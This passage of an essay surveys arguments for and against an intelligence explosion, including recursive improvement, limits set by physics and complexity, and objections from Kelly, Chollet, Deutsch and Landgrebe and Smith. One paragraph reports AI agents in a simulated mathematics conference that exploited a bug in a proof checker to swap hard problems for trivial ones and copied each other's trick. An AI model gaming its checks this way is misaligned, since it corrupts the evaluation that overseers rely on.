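People have never had a method like that for increasing their own intelligence. Genewein and colleagues distinguish three ways a population of minds can improve: changing the design of each mind, accumulating knowledge and tools, and dividing up the work. Genes change slowly, so people have relied on the other two, through books, schools and specialised jobs. AI developers can use all three. Yudkowsky similarly says that agriculture, science and computers all arrived without anyone being able to enlarge a brain or speed up a neuron.

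Chalmers's argument has a gap, though. By his definitions, AI need only match an average person, while AI+ must surpass the most intelligent one. A method could be easy to improve at first, take machines from average to very good, and then stop working before they reached the top of the human range. It would be extendible in the ordinary sense but would never produce AI+.

One reason this could happen is the "abstraction barrier", a hypothesis from Alexander Lerchner, one of Genewein's co-authors. Present models learn mainly from what people have written, so they may be able to recombine human concepts but not form new ones. Genewein and colleagues imagine a model trained on as much text as a modern one, but whose text includes only science known before Newton. They think it would be highly unlikely to reason its way to general relativity, because it would lack calculus, universal gravitation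 and electromagnetism.

No human could have done that either. Getting from pre-Newtonian science to relativity took many people more than two centuries, and each started from their predecessors' concepts. A fairer test would be whether the model could take the next step, as Newton did. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, has already surpassed the best human players at chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by training on games against itself. This worked because the rules of a game settle who has won. In the natural sciences, a new concept has to be tested against the world, which takes longer.

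The barrier might also matter less than it appears. Genewein and colleagues suggest that AI's discoveries so far, including new theorems, mostly explore concepts that people supplied. But if intelligence means performance, exploring those concepts better than any human can would still be a significant enhancement. Genewein and colleagues also mention a recent AI-written proof about when the equations of fluid flow break down, a very hard problem within human mathematics.

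### Could humans be at a local peak?

One objection to Chalmers's extension step is that humans may be at a local peak, with no easy path from minds like theirs to better ones. He answers only that this has little plausibility in advance, which dismisses the objection too quickly.

We can picture all possible minds as a landscape, with similar designs close together and more intelligent ones higher up. On a local peak, every small change makes the mind worse, though a very different design may be more intelligent. Evolution gets stuck on local peaks because each generation has to survive, so it can't pass through a long series of worse designs to reach a better one. The human brain is quite possibly on a local peak, in which case small adjustments to it, with drugs for example, would mostly do harm.

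Unlike evolution, engineers can build a hundred machines that don't work, throw them away and start somewhere else. They can also make changes that no cell could, such as replacing chemical signals with light. Most importantly, machine learning doesn't start from the human brain and modify it, so it need not pass through the same part of the landscape of possible designs. If the human brain is at a local peak, that would be a serious obstacle to improving people and perhaps emulations, but we could infer little from it about other machines.

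For all these machines to stop at the human level as well, progress would have to become much harder just past it, and Yudkowsky knows of no reason why it should. *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (Loosemore 2011) makes a similar argument about hardware. The brain is slow because of its chemistry, and the speed of light will eventually limit electronic machines. It would be a strange coincidence if these two unrelated limits took effect at the same level of performance.

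A limit on machine intelligence near the human level would be a coincidence only if nothing connected the two. Human-written training data connects them, because a system that learns by imitating people could well level off near their ability. Human judges connect them too, because they may not recognise an answer better than any they could give. A plateau near human level would therefore be unsurprising in AI trained this way, and to get past it developers would have to find training methods that depend less on people.

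A more philosophical argument for a ceiling comes from Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder* (2002), in which a "General Intelligence Theorem" implies that any mind at the human level can already think about anything thinkable, so superintelligences don't exist. The theorem draws on a real result in computer science, that a universal computer can simulate any other computer if it has enough time and memory. Yudkowsky replies that being able to simulate a better mind is very different from being one. A person who can't understand linear algebra, but has endless patience and an endless paper tape, could simulate von Neumann's brain by hand, one symbol at a time, and would still not understand linear algebra.

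Yudkowsky takes another kind of threshold more seriously. Perhaps humans achieve so much more than chimpanzees mainly because language lets them pool their knowledge, and a species can acquire language only once. If so, the gap between chimpanzees and humans is a poor guide to what lies above humans. He suspects that people are barely past this threshold, since they can't transfer a complete skill from one head to another. But he grants that even this limited ability to share knowledge might already bring most of the benefit.

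### What digital minds can do that brains can't

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages that digital minds have and that grow as computers become more powerful. The right-hand column sorts them by the kinds of gain that Bostrom distinguished.

| Advantage | What it allows | Main kind of gain |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output speed | Current models can read several books in seconds | Speed |
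| Internal processing speed | Extra computing runs a line of thought faster or follows many lines at once | Speed, perhaps quality |
| Working memory and memorisation | A system can keep far more in view, and current models memorise large parts of the internet | Quality |
| Independence from any one machine | The same system can move to faster or more efficient hardware | Speed |
| Lossless copying | Each copy keeps everything the original learned, and developers can pause or restore it | Collective |
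| Sharing of experience | Many copies can learn from what happened to any one of them | Collective |

Most of these make minds faster or more numerous. A larger working memory is the clearest candidate for making a single mind better. Bostrom suggests that a mind able to hold many more items at once might see at a glance relationships that people can only work through piece by piece.

Machines would have large collective advantages because people share skill so poorly. Human geniuses, as Loosemore puts it, have to be rebuilt from scratch in every generation, whereas one AI that had become a world expert could be copied to produce a community of experts. Bostrom imagines a billion copies of a program that synchronise what they have learned every hour. He adds that this needs a common format for memories, which the first brain emulations would not have.

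Yudkowsky uses a 1999 chess match to illustrate how hard it is for people to combine their intelligence. Garry Kasparov, the world champion, played over the internet against a team. More than 50,000 people joined the team at some point, and about 5,000 voted on a typical move. The team played far better than its best members could have played alone, but Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves. Yudkowsky argues that the team would have made better use of its numbers if it could have copied its strongest player's skill into everyone else. He later added that Kasparov had been reading the team's online discussions, which weakens the evidence considerably.

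Exact copies share the same blind spots. Genewein and colleagues point out that human groups benefit from diversity as well as from parallel work, and they leave open whether many copies of one model can benefit from diversity too. They also report the computer scientist Neil Lawrence's suggestion that slow communication has helped people. Because humans can take in and pass on so little, they have to compress the world into deep, simple models. A machine that can take in everything might never learn to do that.

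Still, Genewein and colleagues doubt that AI will level off at about the human level, at least if groups of AI systems count as well as single ones. They are most confident about large groups of machines, where the table also best supports their view.

### A year of thought in under four days

Speed is the easiest of these gains to calculate. A mind that runs 100 times faster than a person's would do a year of thinking in 3.65 days. A project that consists only of thought, as in pure mathematics, would speed up a hundredfold. The gain shrinks quickly if the project includes experiments that take as long as before. The table shows a project that takes a human researcher one year.

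| Share of the year spent waiting for experiments | Time with a mind 100 times faster | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.65 days | 100 times |
| 1% | 7.3 days | 50 times |
| 10% | 40 days | 9 times |
| 50% | 184 days | 2 times |

If half of a year-long project is spent waiting, even infinitely fast thought can't shorten it to less than six months. Yudkowsky gives astronomy as an example, saying that doubling the speed of every astronomer's mind would make them twice as frustrated about telescope time.

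Yudkowsky and Loosemore both think most research is different. Yudkowsky observes that most laboratories close at night, so the scarce resource must be the researchers, who need sleep, rather than the equipment. Loosemore notes that companies complain about the cost and shortage of research staff, not about nature being too slow. These are good reasons to think faster minds would help today, but they don't show that minds 100 times faster would help 100 times as much. A laboratory open eight hours a day can triple the use of its equipment by running around the clock. To do more than that, it needs more equipment or quicker experiments.

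A faster mind might well find quicker experiments. Loosemore's example is a researcher who would normally wait for a silicon crystal to grow, but might get the same information from a clever test on a tiny scale. Faster thinkers would also have a strong reason to invest in better instruments. Yudkowsky concedes that instruments take much longer to build than software takes to rewrite, so waiting could still delay an intelligence explosion. Faster thinking also would not speed up some of the things being studied. Genewein and colleagues mention living organisms, economies and the weather, which nobody can simulate precisely enough to make observation unnecessary.

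Arithmetic does not always support claims about the speed of discovery, even where no experiment is needed. Loosemore says that AI scientists thinking 1,000 times faster than humans could go from school physics to relativity in a day. A day at that speed is equivalent to 1,000 days of human thought, or less than three years. Einstein took about nine years from leaving school in 1896 to publishing special relativity in 1905, and he relied on measurements other people had made.

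Like Chalmers, Yudkowsky does not think that faster thinking alone amounts to superintelligence. If intelligence is measured by performance, though, whether speed is enough depends on the task. A system that did a century of mathematics in a year would be far ahead of any mathematician, but a system studying aging would not get so far ahead of biologists, because it would have to wait for its mice to age.

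### How independent are the routes?

Each of the arguments so far could fail for a particular technology, so it matters that there is more than one possible route. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom wrote that several paths should eventually lead to superintelligence, though nobody knows which will do so first. Genewein and colleagues describe four paths from human-level AI to superintelligence. Developers could keep scaling up computing, models and data, or they could discover new kinds of algorithm. Large groups of AI systems could become far more capable than any member. Or AI could improve AI, in a loop. Chalmers adds improving human brains through genetics, drugs, surgery, education or implants.

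The strength of this argument depends on how much the routes share obstacles. Suppose there are four routes and each has a 30 percent chance of working. If they are independent, the chance that at least one works is 76 percent. Now suppose there is a 50 percent chance that some obstacle blocks all four, and that otherwise each route has an independent 60 percent chance. Each route still has a 30 percent chance overall, but the chance that at least one works falls to 49 percent. If the routes all succeed or fail together, it is 30 percent.

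The real routes overlap a good deal. AI that improves AI is barely a separate route, because it still has to find better algorithms, better data or more computing. All four of Genewein's routes begin with human-level AI, so none of them helps if that is never built. Scaling and large groups of AI systems both need enormous numbers of chips and a lot of energy. Loosemore says an AI that finds its software too complicated to improve can instead move to hardware that runs a thousand times faster. This fallback is weak, because the speed of individual processors had hardly risen since 2004, as Yudkowsky had already noticed by 2013.

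Another shared obstacle is that work better than any human's is hard to judge. Training, self-improvement and the management of AI groups all need a way to tell good results from bad ones. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated conference in which AI agents tried to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it swap a problem for a trivial one, and other agents copied the trick. Some agents objected and organised a boycott, so a group may be able to correct itself. But on any of these routes, a system that improves by raising a faulty score gets better at the wrong thing.

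Genewein and colleagues think that collectives of models could get past the abstraction barrier even if single models can't. This isn't obvious, because human societies developed new concepts through members who could form them. A million systems that all lacked this ability might only recombine old ideas faster.

Improving human brains is the most independent route, since it needs no training data, advanced chips or human-level AI. It is also the route that would be most obstructed if the brain is at a local peak, where small changes tend to make it worse. The case is stronger because this would not stop work on AI, and geneticists would not be stopped by whatever might keep machines from learning beyond human concepts. Progress on one route could also help another, since AI that was only as good as a human scientist could still speed up research on the brain.

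A sceptic who wants to rule out every route therefore has to find an obstacle to each one, or a single obstacle that blocks them all. The broadest single obstacle would be that no mind could be much more intelligent than a human, or that "more intelligent" has no clear meaning beyond the human range.

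## The case that the idea is confused or the goal impossible

Some sceptics think they have found an obstacle that broad. One view is that intelligence isn't a single quantity, so nobody can say what having much more of it would mean. Another is that machines can't have minds as good as human ones. The physicist David Deutsch accepts that people could build machines with such minds but thinks human minds can already understand anything there is to understand. These views are hard to hold together, because people who deny that intelligence is one quantity tend to describe the human mind as specialised, while Deutsch describes it as universal.

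### No ladder of minds

People who expect superintelligence often place all minds on one line. Yudkowsky (2008), in *My Childhood Role Model*, puts the "village idiot" and Einstein almost side by side, with the chimpanzee much further away. The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, denies that such a line exists. He argues that if it did, zoologists could rank a parrot, an octopus, a horse and a gorilla by intelligence, but they have no way to measure this. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is much worse than people at most other things. Kelly sees every mind as a bundle of many abilities that vary separately, with the human bundle in a corner of the space of possible minds.

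Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase. He expects AI to produce many unfamiliar kinds of mind, most of them better than people at something and none better at everything. He argues that engineers always face trade-offs, so a machine that does every job will do each one worse than a machine built for that job alone. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) likewise questions whether humans are truly general and argues that AI research should aim for specialized systems.

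Trade-offs are strict only when resources are fixed. The scissors on a pocket knife are poor because everything has to fit in a pocket, but a workshop has room for good scissors and a good saw. A mind with a hundred times as much hardware could have separate machinery for many fields, and more for choosing which to use. Kelly himself expects combinations of AI systems to exceed people in many dimensions, and denies only that any one of them will do so in all. But an AI that was worse than people at tasting wine and far better at science, strategy and engineering would still have the abilities that concern people who worry about an intelligence explosion.

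The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel make a more careful version of the objection in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026). They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments, much as Legg and Hutter do, but they object to adding up the results into a total. Anyone who wants a total has to sort an immense number of goals and environments into types and decide how much each type counts. Two ways of doing this that are about equally plausible might give the same system very different scores. Legg and Hutter's formula has its own version of this problem, since favouring simple environments is a choice, and which ones count as simple depends on the programming language.

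This matters for an intelligence explosion because exponential growth has to be growth in some quantity. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think any single measure of intelligence would be arbitrary.

The invented scores below show how much of the ordinary idea survives.

| | Mathematics | Writing | Driving | Average with equal weights | Average if driving counts for 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
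| Machine A | 40 | 12 | 2 | 18 | 6.8 |
| Machine B | 40 | 15 | 12 | 22 | 15 |

Whether machine A is more intelligent than the person depends on how much weight each task gets, and no fact about either of them settles that. Machine B is better than the person at every task, so it ranks above the person under any weights. Calling B more intelligent isn't confused, even if the speaker can't say by how much. If B were worse at one minor task, it would rank below the person only under a very odd set of weights.

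Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to have "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman abilities with mistakes few people would make. An image classifier, for example, may do very well on ordinary photographs but mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. They reject critics' claim that such mistakes prove the system understands nothing, because optical illusions fool people just as absurdly and nobody concludes that people lack general intelligence. By the same reasoning, a high score on an IQ test is weak evidence of what else a machine can do.

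They also think people will probably keep some advantages as long as their minds and AI have different designs. This forecast doesn't follow from the point about arbitrary weights. A different design explains why a machine's weaknesses turn up in unexpected places, but developers who found a weakness might still be able to fix it.

### Strength, and a box of steroids

Many ordinary words have the same fault as "intelligence" and remain useful. In *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023), on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander compares intelligence to strength. The boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother, meaning he would beat her at lifting weights, wrestling, gripping and so on. There may be no answer to whether Tyson is stronger than Arnold Schwarzenegger, since one might box better and the other lift more. The word "strength" is still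 useful, but only because people who are strong in one way are usually strong in others.

The parts of human intelligence go together about as well as the grip strength of a person's two hands. Alexander gives a correlation of 0.72 between the verbal and mathematical halves of the SAT, an American university entrance test, and the correlation for grip strength is 0.76. A correlation of 0.72 means that one score accounts for about half the variation in the other, so a person can still write very well and be bad at mathematics.

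Alexander uses an example to show that a feedback loop can be understood without an exact theory of the trait it increases. He imagines a box of steroids with a very tight lid. Anyone strong enough to open the box can take the steroids and become even stronger, which is clear without an exact theory of strength. Alexander claims only that an intelligence explosion is a coherent idea, and he leaves open whether one will occur.

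Human abilities are correlated partly because they share causes, such as health, schooling and the brain itself, and machines need not share those causes. For machines, Alexander cites evidence that OpenAI's GPT-4 beat GPT-3 and GPT-2 on both halves of the SAT, and that more computing and data improve many abilities at once. Both findings are compatible with strange intelligence, because abilities can improve together from very unequal starting points.

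### Chalmers's version without intelligence

Chalmers shows that the argument for an explosion can be made without the word "intelligence". It needs a capacity G that helps to produce more of itself, and a capacity H that people care about and that increases with G. For example, G might be programming ability and H might be some kind of reasoning.

Write G(x) for the level of G that a system x has, and G′(x) for the highest level that x can build into another system. Chalmers calls G self-amplifying if two conditions hold:

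1. G′(us) > G(us). People can build a system with more G than they have.
2. If G(a) > G(b), then G′(a)/G′(b) ≥ G(a)/G(b). A better system is better at building by at least the same factor. This has to hold only for systems in the series that starts with people.

The second condition applies the proportionality thesis to G, so G compounds from one generation to the next, as intelligence did in Chalmers's original argument.

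H can be linked to G more loosely, as long as a large enough rise in G eventually produces any given level of H. If a hundredfold rise in H takes a thousandfold rise in G, and G grows 10 percent per generation, H rises a hundredfold in 73 generations. But the link can be so loose that H grows too slowly for the link to matter much. If H starts at 1 and gains one point each time G grows tenfold, H takes nearly 2,400 generations to reach 100 at the same rate of growth in G.

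The many-dimensions objection therefore depends on which abilities rise together. Chalmers regards this as an open question, though he thinks scientific ability is more likely than happiness to rise with G. He adds that G need not bring H directly, as long as it brings the ability to build systems that have H. For example, a program that was very bad at diplomacy might still design another that was good at it.

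A remaining difficulty is that the second condition compares ratios, and "twice as good at programming" is hardly clearer than "twice as intelligent". The ratio becomes clear if G is something countable, such as how little computing a designer's systems need to reach a fixed score. Mike Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, objects that nobody has justified the assumption that intelligence comes in amounts. He may be right, but computing does come in amounts, and an explosion could begin in G measured that way.

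### Chollet's octopus

In a 2017 essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", the AI researcher François Chollet doubted for a different reason that anyone could simply add intelligence. He argued that a brain is one part of a system that also includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* reproduces Chollet's own summary, in which he calls the environment the current bottleneck. In his view, an octopus and a human are each good at being what they are, but a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days. Children who grow up without human culture, he argued, never develop human intelligence.

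Yudkowsky, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered Chollet point by point in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He argued that human children have always grown up among people, so there was no selection pressure for brains that could manage without them. Children's dependence on culture is therefore weak evidence about what an engineer could design. It also doesn't show that a better brain would get no more out of the same culture.

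Chollet also appealed to the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no method of solving problems beats random guessing on average across all possible problems. For example, suppose someone sees two coin flips and must predict the third. There are eight possible sequences of three flips, and if all are equally likely, every rule for predicting is right in four of them. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson called the theorem trivial and thought it a bad sign that Chollet had used it to draw conclusions about AI.

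The theorem covers worlds without patterns, and the real one has many. Yudkowsky's example is Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of heads, after M heads and N tails, as

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

Laplace's rule can learn any fixed bias in a coin, so it is more general than a rule that always gives heads a 73 percent chance. But after HTTHTTHTTHTT it puts the chance of heads at only 5/14, or 36 percent, while a person sees the pattern and confidently expects heads. The person is more general than Laplace's rule. Solomonoff induction, an ideal method that covers every pattern a program could generate, would be more general still, though no real computer can run it. So predictors can be roughly ordered by generality, and humans aren't at the top.

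The octopus comparison fails in a similar way. People have walked on the Moon, where they could not survive unaided, because the physics they had learned on Earth also held there. An octopus has no comparable way to extend its range. Chollet is right that people reached the Moon with a culture's knowledge and tools, but a machine can have those too.

His view has since changed. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet looked for a definition that would let researchers compare AI systems with each other and with humans. He came to separate skill from intelligence, and The Decoder reports that he compares skill to driving on existing roads and intelligence to building new ones. He also created ARC, a series of tests built around unfamiliar puzzles. In March 2026 posts quoted by the economics blog Noahpinion, he calls intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". The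 ratio is how efficiently a mind turns experience into understanding that works in new situations. He writes that raising it is like making a ball rounder, but concedes that intelligent people are not quite at the bound.

Chollet once denied that general intelligence exists, and now claims that people already have most of what is possible. His newer claim gives "more intelligent" a clear meaning. It also allows for machines that learn less efficiently than people but achieve more because they have far more experience to learn from.

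### Can mathematics model a mind?

In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that a mind isn't a machine, using a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel. Gödel had proved that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic leaves some true sentence unproved. Lucas argued that a machine is such a system, and that people can see the truth of the sentence it can't prove. The usual reply is that people can see this only if they know the system is consistent, which they could hardly know about anything as complicated as a human mind.

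Hubert Dreyfus argued in 1972 that people don't think by applying rules to symbols, as the AI programs of the time did. The physicist Roger Penrose argued in 1994 that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers replies that AI need not be an ordinary computer program. If brains use special physical processes, engineers might build devices that use them too. Dreyfus's criticism applies less to neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following rules written by programmers.

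In *Why machines will still not rule the world* (October 2026), Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith restated the case they had made in a 2022 book. They accept that the mind is physical, but argue that human intelligence comes from a complex system, a living body in a natural and social world, which keeps changing and never settles into equilibrium. Computers run algorithms, which implement mathematical models, and mathematics can model such systems only partly and for limited purposes. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that no program will ever reproduce what human intelligence does, however fast the computer.

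The formal part of the argument concerns ergodicity. In an ergodic process, following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Landgrebe and Smith's example of a non-ergodic process is a gamble that multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal chance. The average across players grows by 5 percent a round, but a typical player loses about 5 percent a round. After 100 rounds, players who started with $100 have about $13,000 on average, but the typical player has 52 cents.

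Machine learning depends on the situations a system meets in use being similar to those in its training data. Landgrebe and Smith argue that if human life is non-ergodic, the past is never an adequate sample of the future, so good results in training do not guarantee good results in use.

They answer three objections. The first is based on a theorem that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs. They reply that the theorem doesn't show that training will find the right network, and that it requires a fixed function, which may not exist in a changing world. They are right, so the theorem can't prove that AI is possible.

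The second objection is that a computer could simulate the brain because it could simulate any physical system. Landgrebe and Smith call that a conjecture. They add that nobody could measure the starting state of the brain's roughly 10^26 particles, and that even a perfect simulation would follow only one of the many courses a brain might take. But a brain keeps working through small changes in temperature and chemistry, so a useful simulation need not match every particle. An actual person also follows only one course, so a simulation that behaved like one possible Einstein would be intelligent even if it couldn't predict what the real Einstein did next.

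The third objection is that AI does well on tests. Landgrebe and Smith point to SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems on which leading models scored close to 80 percent. OpenAI stopped reporting results on it in February 2026, after an audit of 138 problems found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them and signs that models had seen some solutions in training. On a harder test with unpublished code, leading models at first scored about 23 percent. Landgrebe and Smith grant that flawed tests don't show that models lack the ability, and so don't prove their thesis.

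The argument is weakest in assuming that a machine must model how people achieve something in order to match what they achieve. Aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. Landgrebe and Smith hold that the human brain responds well to non-ergodic situations without preparation. If so, a physical system can cope with a changing world without containing a complete model of it, and evolution produced that system without any mathematics. They would need to show why training could never produce another such system. The gamble doesn't support their case, because it is non-ergodic and yet a few lines of code model it perfectly.

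They do make a testable prediction. On tests that developers can't prepare for, they expect machines to fail with "token sequences that are absent from their training material". Taken literally, this was false long ago, because almost any long conversation contains sequences that nobody has written before. A fairer reading is that machines will fail at new kinds of problem.

Landgrebe and Smith grant that models show measurable but more modest ability on tests designed to keep the answers out of the training data. Mathematics is a harder case for their argument, because in October OpenAI's models proved a conjecture that had been open since 1991, so the proof can't have been in the training data.

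Even if Landgrebe and Smith were right, their argument would apply only to machines. Nobody needs a mathematical model of a brain to improve one with a drug or a genetic change, just as farmers didn't need a model of a cow to breed better cattle.

### Deutsch's universal explainers

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch argues that some abilities are all or nothing. Roman numerals become unwieldy for large numbers, but the decimal system can express any whole number, so no other system can express more of them. Universal computers are another example. Deutsch thinks people crossed a similar threshold when they became able to create explanations. He considers the claim that something in nature is beyond human understanding, even with unlimited time and memory, no better than an appeal to magic. He concludes that other minds could surpass people only in speed and memory, which people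 could also add to their own minds.

So he is unimpressed by the prospect of AI. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, a collection of objections and replies, quotes his remark that "we already have billions of humans".

Doug Bailey (1998), in *Ultimate Potential of SI versus HI/>HI*, reached a similar position during that year's mailing-list debate. He imagined giving a superintelligence all that people knew about physics in 1600. He thought it would probably arrive at general relativity before 1915, but people discovered the theory too, by a longer route. Bailey couldn't think of anything a superintelligence could discover that people never would. He conceded that he might be wrong if human thought has some basic limit.

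The universality of computers doesn't show that human understanding is universal. As Yudkowsky's reply to Egan's theorem illustrates, a person could carry out every step of a better mind's thinking by hand and understand none of it. Deutsch must also claim that people can turn any such list of steps into an explanation they understand, and his main support for this is that the alternative seems like magic to him. But dogs can't understand calculus, and that doesn't require magic, though Deutsch would say that dogs never crossed the threshold for universal understanding.

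Even if he is right, differences in speed and memory could still decide almost everything in practice. Kelly, who has no sympathy for the idea of superintelligence, points out that computers are equivalent only if they have unlimited time and storage, which no real computer has. Someone who reads a book a day for 60 years gets through about 22,000 books. At that rate, a library of 10 million would take over 27,000 years, so a person who could understand every book in it would never know what most of them contain.

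*Davidmanheim's Shortform* (Davidmanheim, 2025) notes that people can follow the games of the chess program AlphaZero and mostly see what it is doing. That fits Deutsch's claim very well, but AlphaZero would still beat any of them, because a player who needs a week to understand a move made in a minute would run out of time.

Memory is also harder to add than Deutsch's argument suggests. In *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Alex Towell points out that a person can store 500 variables in a notebook but can't think about them all together. He says people can keep about seven items in mind at once, a little above Bostrom's figure. There are about 1.5 × 10^15 ways to choose seven variables from 500, and checking one group a second would take 47 million years. Nobody would search this way, and a good theory might make most of the groups irrelevant, but a mind that could take in all 500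 variables might see the pattern that suggests the theory. Even if Deutsch calls this a difference in memory, it would still be a quality gain in Bostrom's sense if no human could find the pattern in a lifetime.

If his claim is true, no mind could be as far above people as people are above mice, in the sense of having thoughts people could never understand with any amount of time and help. Vinge's "strong superhumanity" would also be impossible, unless it meant only more speed and memory. People who enlarged their own minds could in principle catch up with any machine. Every correct plan an AI made would have an explanation that a person could follow, although one with a billion steps would take about 32 years to read at a step a second.

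## The case that gains are possible but soon run out

Many people who expect machines to surpass the best human minds doubt that machines will go much further. The computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, predicted superhuman machines within 30 or 40 years but no runaway growth afterwards. Some who hold this view think intelligence has a ceiling not far above the human level. Others think each improvement will be so much harder than the last that progress will dwindle, whether or not there is a ceiling. Still others think more intelligent minds would achieve little more than people do, because skilled people already do many important tasks about as well as possible.

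### The limits that physics sets

Rolf Landauer worked out in 1961 that erasing one bit of information (a single 0 or 1) releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules.

An AI chip such as Nvidia's B200 does roughly 2 × 10^15 arithmetic operations a second on about 1,000 watts, so each operation takes about 5 × 10^−13 joules. If an operation erases 1,000 bits, which is a rough guess, Landauer's minimum energy for erasing them is 2.9 × 10^−18 joules, and the chip uses about 170,000 times that. Walsh cites Koomey's law, the observation that computations per joule have doubled every 19 months. At that rate chips would reach the minimum in about 28 years, though progress has been slower since about 2000. Computers that avoid erasing bits could in principle use even less energy.

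The brain runs on 20 watts and sends up to 2 × 10^16 synaptic signals a second. At that peak rate, it spends about 10^−15 joules on each signal, some 350 times what an ideal chip would need for one operation. Ideal chips running on a gigawatt could do as many operations a second as 17 billion brains send signals. Nobody knows how many operations it takes to replace one signal, but the energy limit clearly allows far more computation than a single brain does.

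Limits on speed are far more distant. In *Quantum Noise and Information* (1967), Hans Bremermann argued that a kilogram of matter can process at most about 1.4 × 10^50 bits a second, its mass times the square of the speed of light, divided by Planck's constant. In *Ultimate Physical Limits to Computation* (2000), Seth Lloyd put the maximum at 2E/(πħ) operations a second, where E is the computer's energy and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. That is 5.4 × 10^50 for a kilogram of matter turned entirely into energy. If a one-kilogram computer now does 10^15 operations a second and its speed doubles every two years, it would take almost 240 years to reach Lloyd's limit. Lloyd's computer would also be hotter than the centre of the Sun, so the practical limit must be much lower.

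A computer the size of a planet would have to work more like a civilisation than a single mind, because a signal travelling at the speed of light takes about 43 milliseconds to cover the Earth's diameter. A 2-gigahertz processor completes 85 million cycles in that time.

Genewein and colleagues list physics as one of six kinds of limit that would apply to any superintelligence.

| Kind of limit | What it restricts |
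|---|---|
| Physics | The speed of signals, the energy cost of computing, and how much a given space can compute and store |
| Real time | Experiments that nobody can simulate accurately take as long as the world takes |
| Handling matter | Some logically possible arrangements of matter can't exist in a finite space or with finite energy, and building anything takes time |
| Ignorance | Measurements have finite precision, and a mind can't control what it can't predict |
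| Complexity | Some problems need impractical amounts of computing |
| Logic | No method can answer every mathematical question |

They point out that it is hard to use such a list to forecast any particular ability, such as curing ageing. Physics rules out signals faster than light, but it doesn't settle whether a cleverer biologist would succeed.

### Problems that stay hard for everyone

The clearest logical limit is the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly predict, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If such a predictor existed, someone could write a second program that runs the predictor on its own code and then does the opposite of what it predicts. As far as anyone knows, people can't solve the halting problem either, so we can't use it to judge how far a machine could surpass them.

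Other problems are solvable but take too long. Suppose someone wants the best combination of 100 items, each of which can be in or out. There are 2^100 combinations, and a computer that checked 10^18 a second would need about 40,000 years to try them all. A computer a million times faster would finish in about two weeks, but it would need about 40,000 years for 120 items.

Walsh concludes that even exponential progress is not enough to solve problems like these. He acknowledges that much of AI consists of shortcuts that avoid an exhaustive search, but thinks there are limits to how good they can be. Yet such shortcuts let mathematicians in 2006 find the shortest route through 85,900 points on a computer chip, even though the number of possible routes has more than 380,000 digits. Genewein and colleagues observe that brute force fails almost everywhere outside toy problems and the large gains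 come from searching more cleverly. The difficulty of exhaustive search is therefore partly a reason to want more intelligence.

Some of these limits also rest on unproved assumptions. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, for example, is the conjecture that every method for solving certain logic problems requires an exponentially long calculation. AI systems have already produced candidate refutations of it, according to Genewein and colleagues.

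In chaotic systems such as the weather, small measurement errors keep growing, which limits how far ahead anyone can predict. If errors double every day, measurements that are a thousand times more precise extend a forecast by only ten days. A superintelligence could make better instruments and models, but each further ten days would still require measurements another thousand times more precise.

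### AIXI, the best possible learner

Hutter's ideal agent AIXI shows the limit on intelligence that would remain if computing power were unlimited. AIXI treats every computable environment as a possible description of the world it is in, and gives more weight to those with short programs, as in the Legg and Hutter formula. It adjusts the weights after every observation and then chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No agent can score higher than AIXI on that formula, so Genewein and colleagues place it at the top of the scale of machine intelligence.

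AIXI has to learn which world it is in, and it can't predict a fair coin better than chance, but it learns extremely fast. Suppose the world produces a series of 0s and 1s according to a program K bits long. Then the expected total of the squared differences between AIXI's probabilities and the true ones is at most (ln 2 / 2) × K, even over an infinite future. For a world whose rules fit into 1,000 bits, the total is less than 350.

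If the reward in each environment lies between 0 and 1, the Legg and Hutter score can never exceed 1, because the environments' weights add up to less than 1. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), Hutter defines an intelligence singularity as infinite intelligence in finite time and considers whether an upper bound on intelligence would prevent one. The bound rules out a singularity on the Legg and Hutter scale, but systems with close scores can still differ enormously in ability.

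In chess, for example, nobody can win more than 100 percent of the points against a given opponent, but Elo ratings, the usual measure of chess strength, have no maximum. A player rated 800 Elo above an opponent should take 99 percent of the points, and a player rated 1,200 above the same opponent should take 99.9 percent. Those scores are almost equal, but the stronger of the two players would take about 91 percent of the points against the other.

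Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can calculate the weights. Researchers can write programs that approximate it and improve with more computing, but the simplest ones improve very slowly. A method that tries every program up to a given length has to try about a thousand times as many each time that length increases by 10 bits. So AIXI gives an upper bound, but it doesn't show how close to that bound anyone could get.

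### Are the limits far above us?

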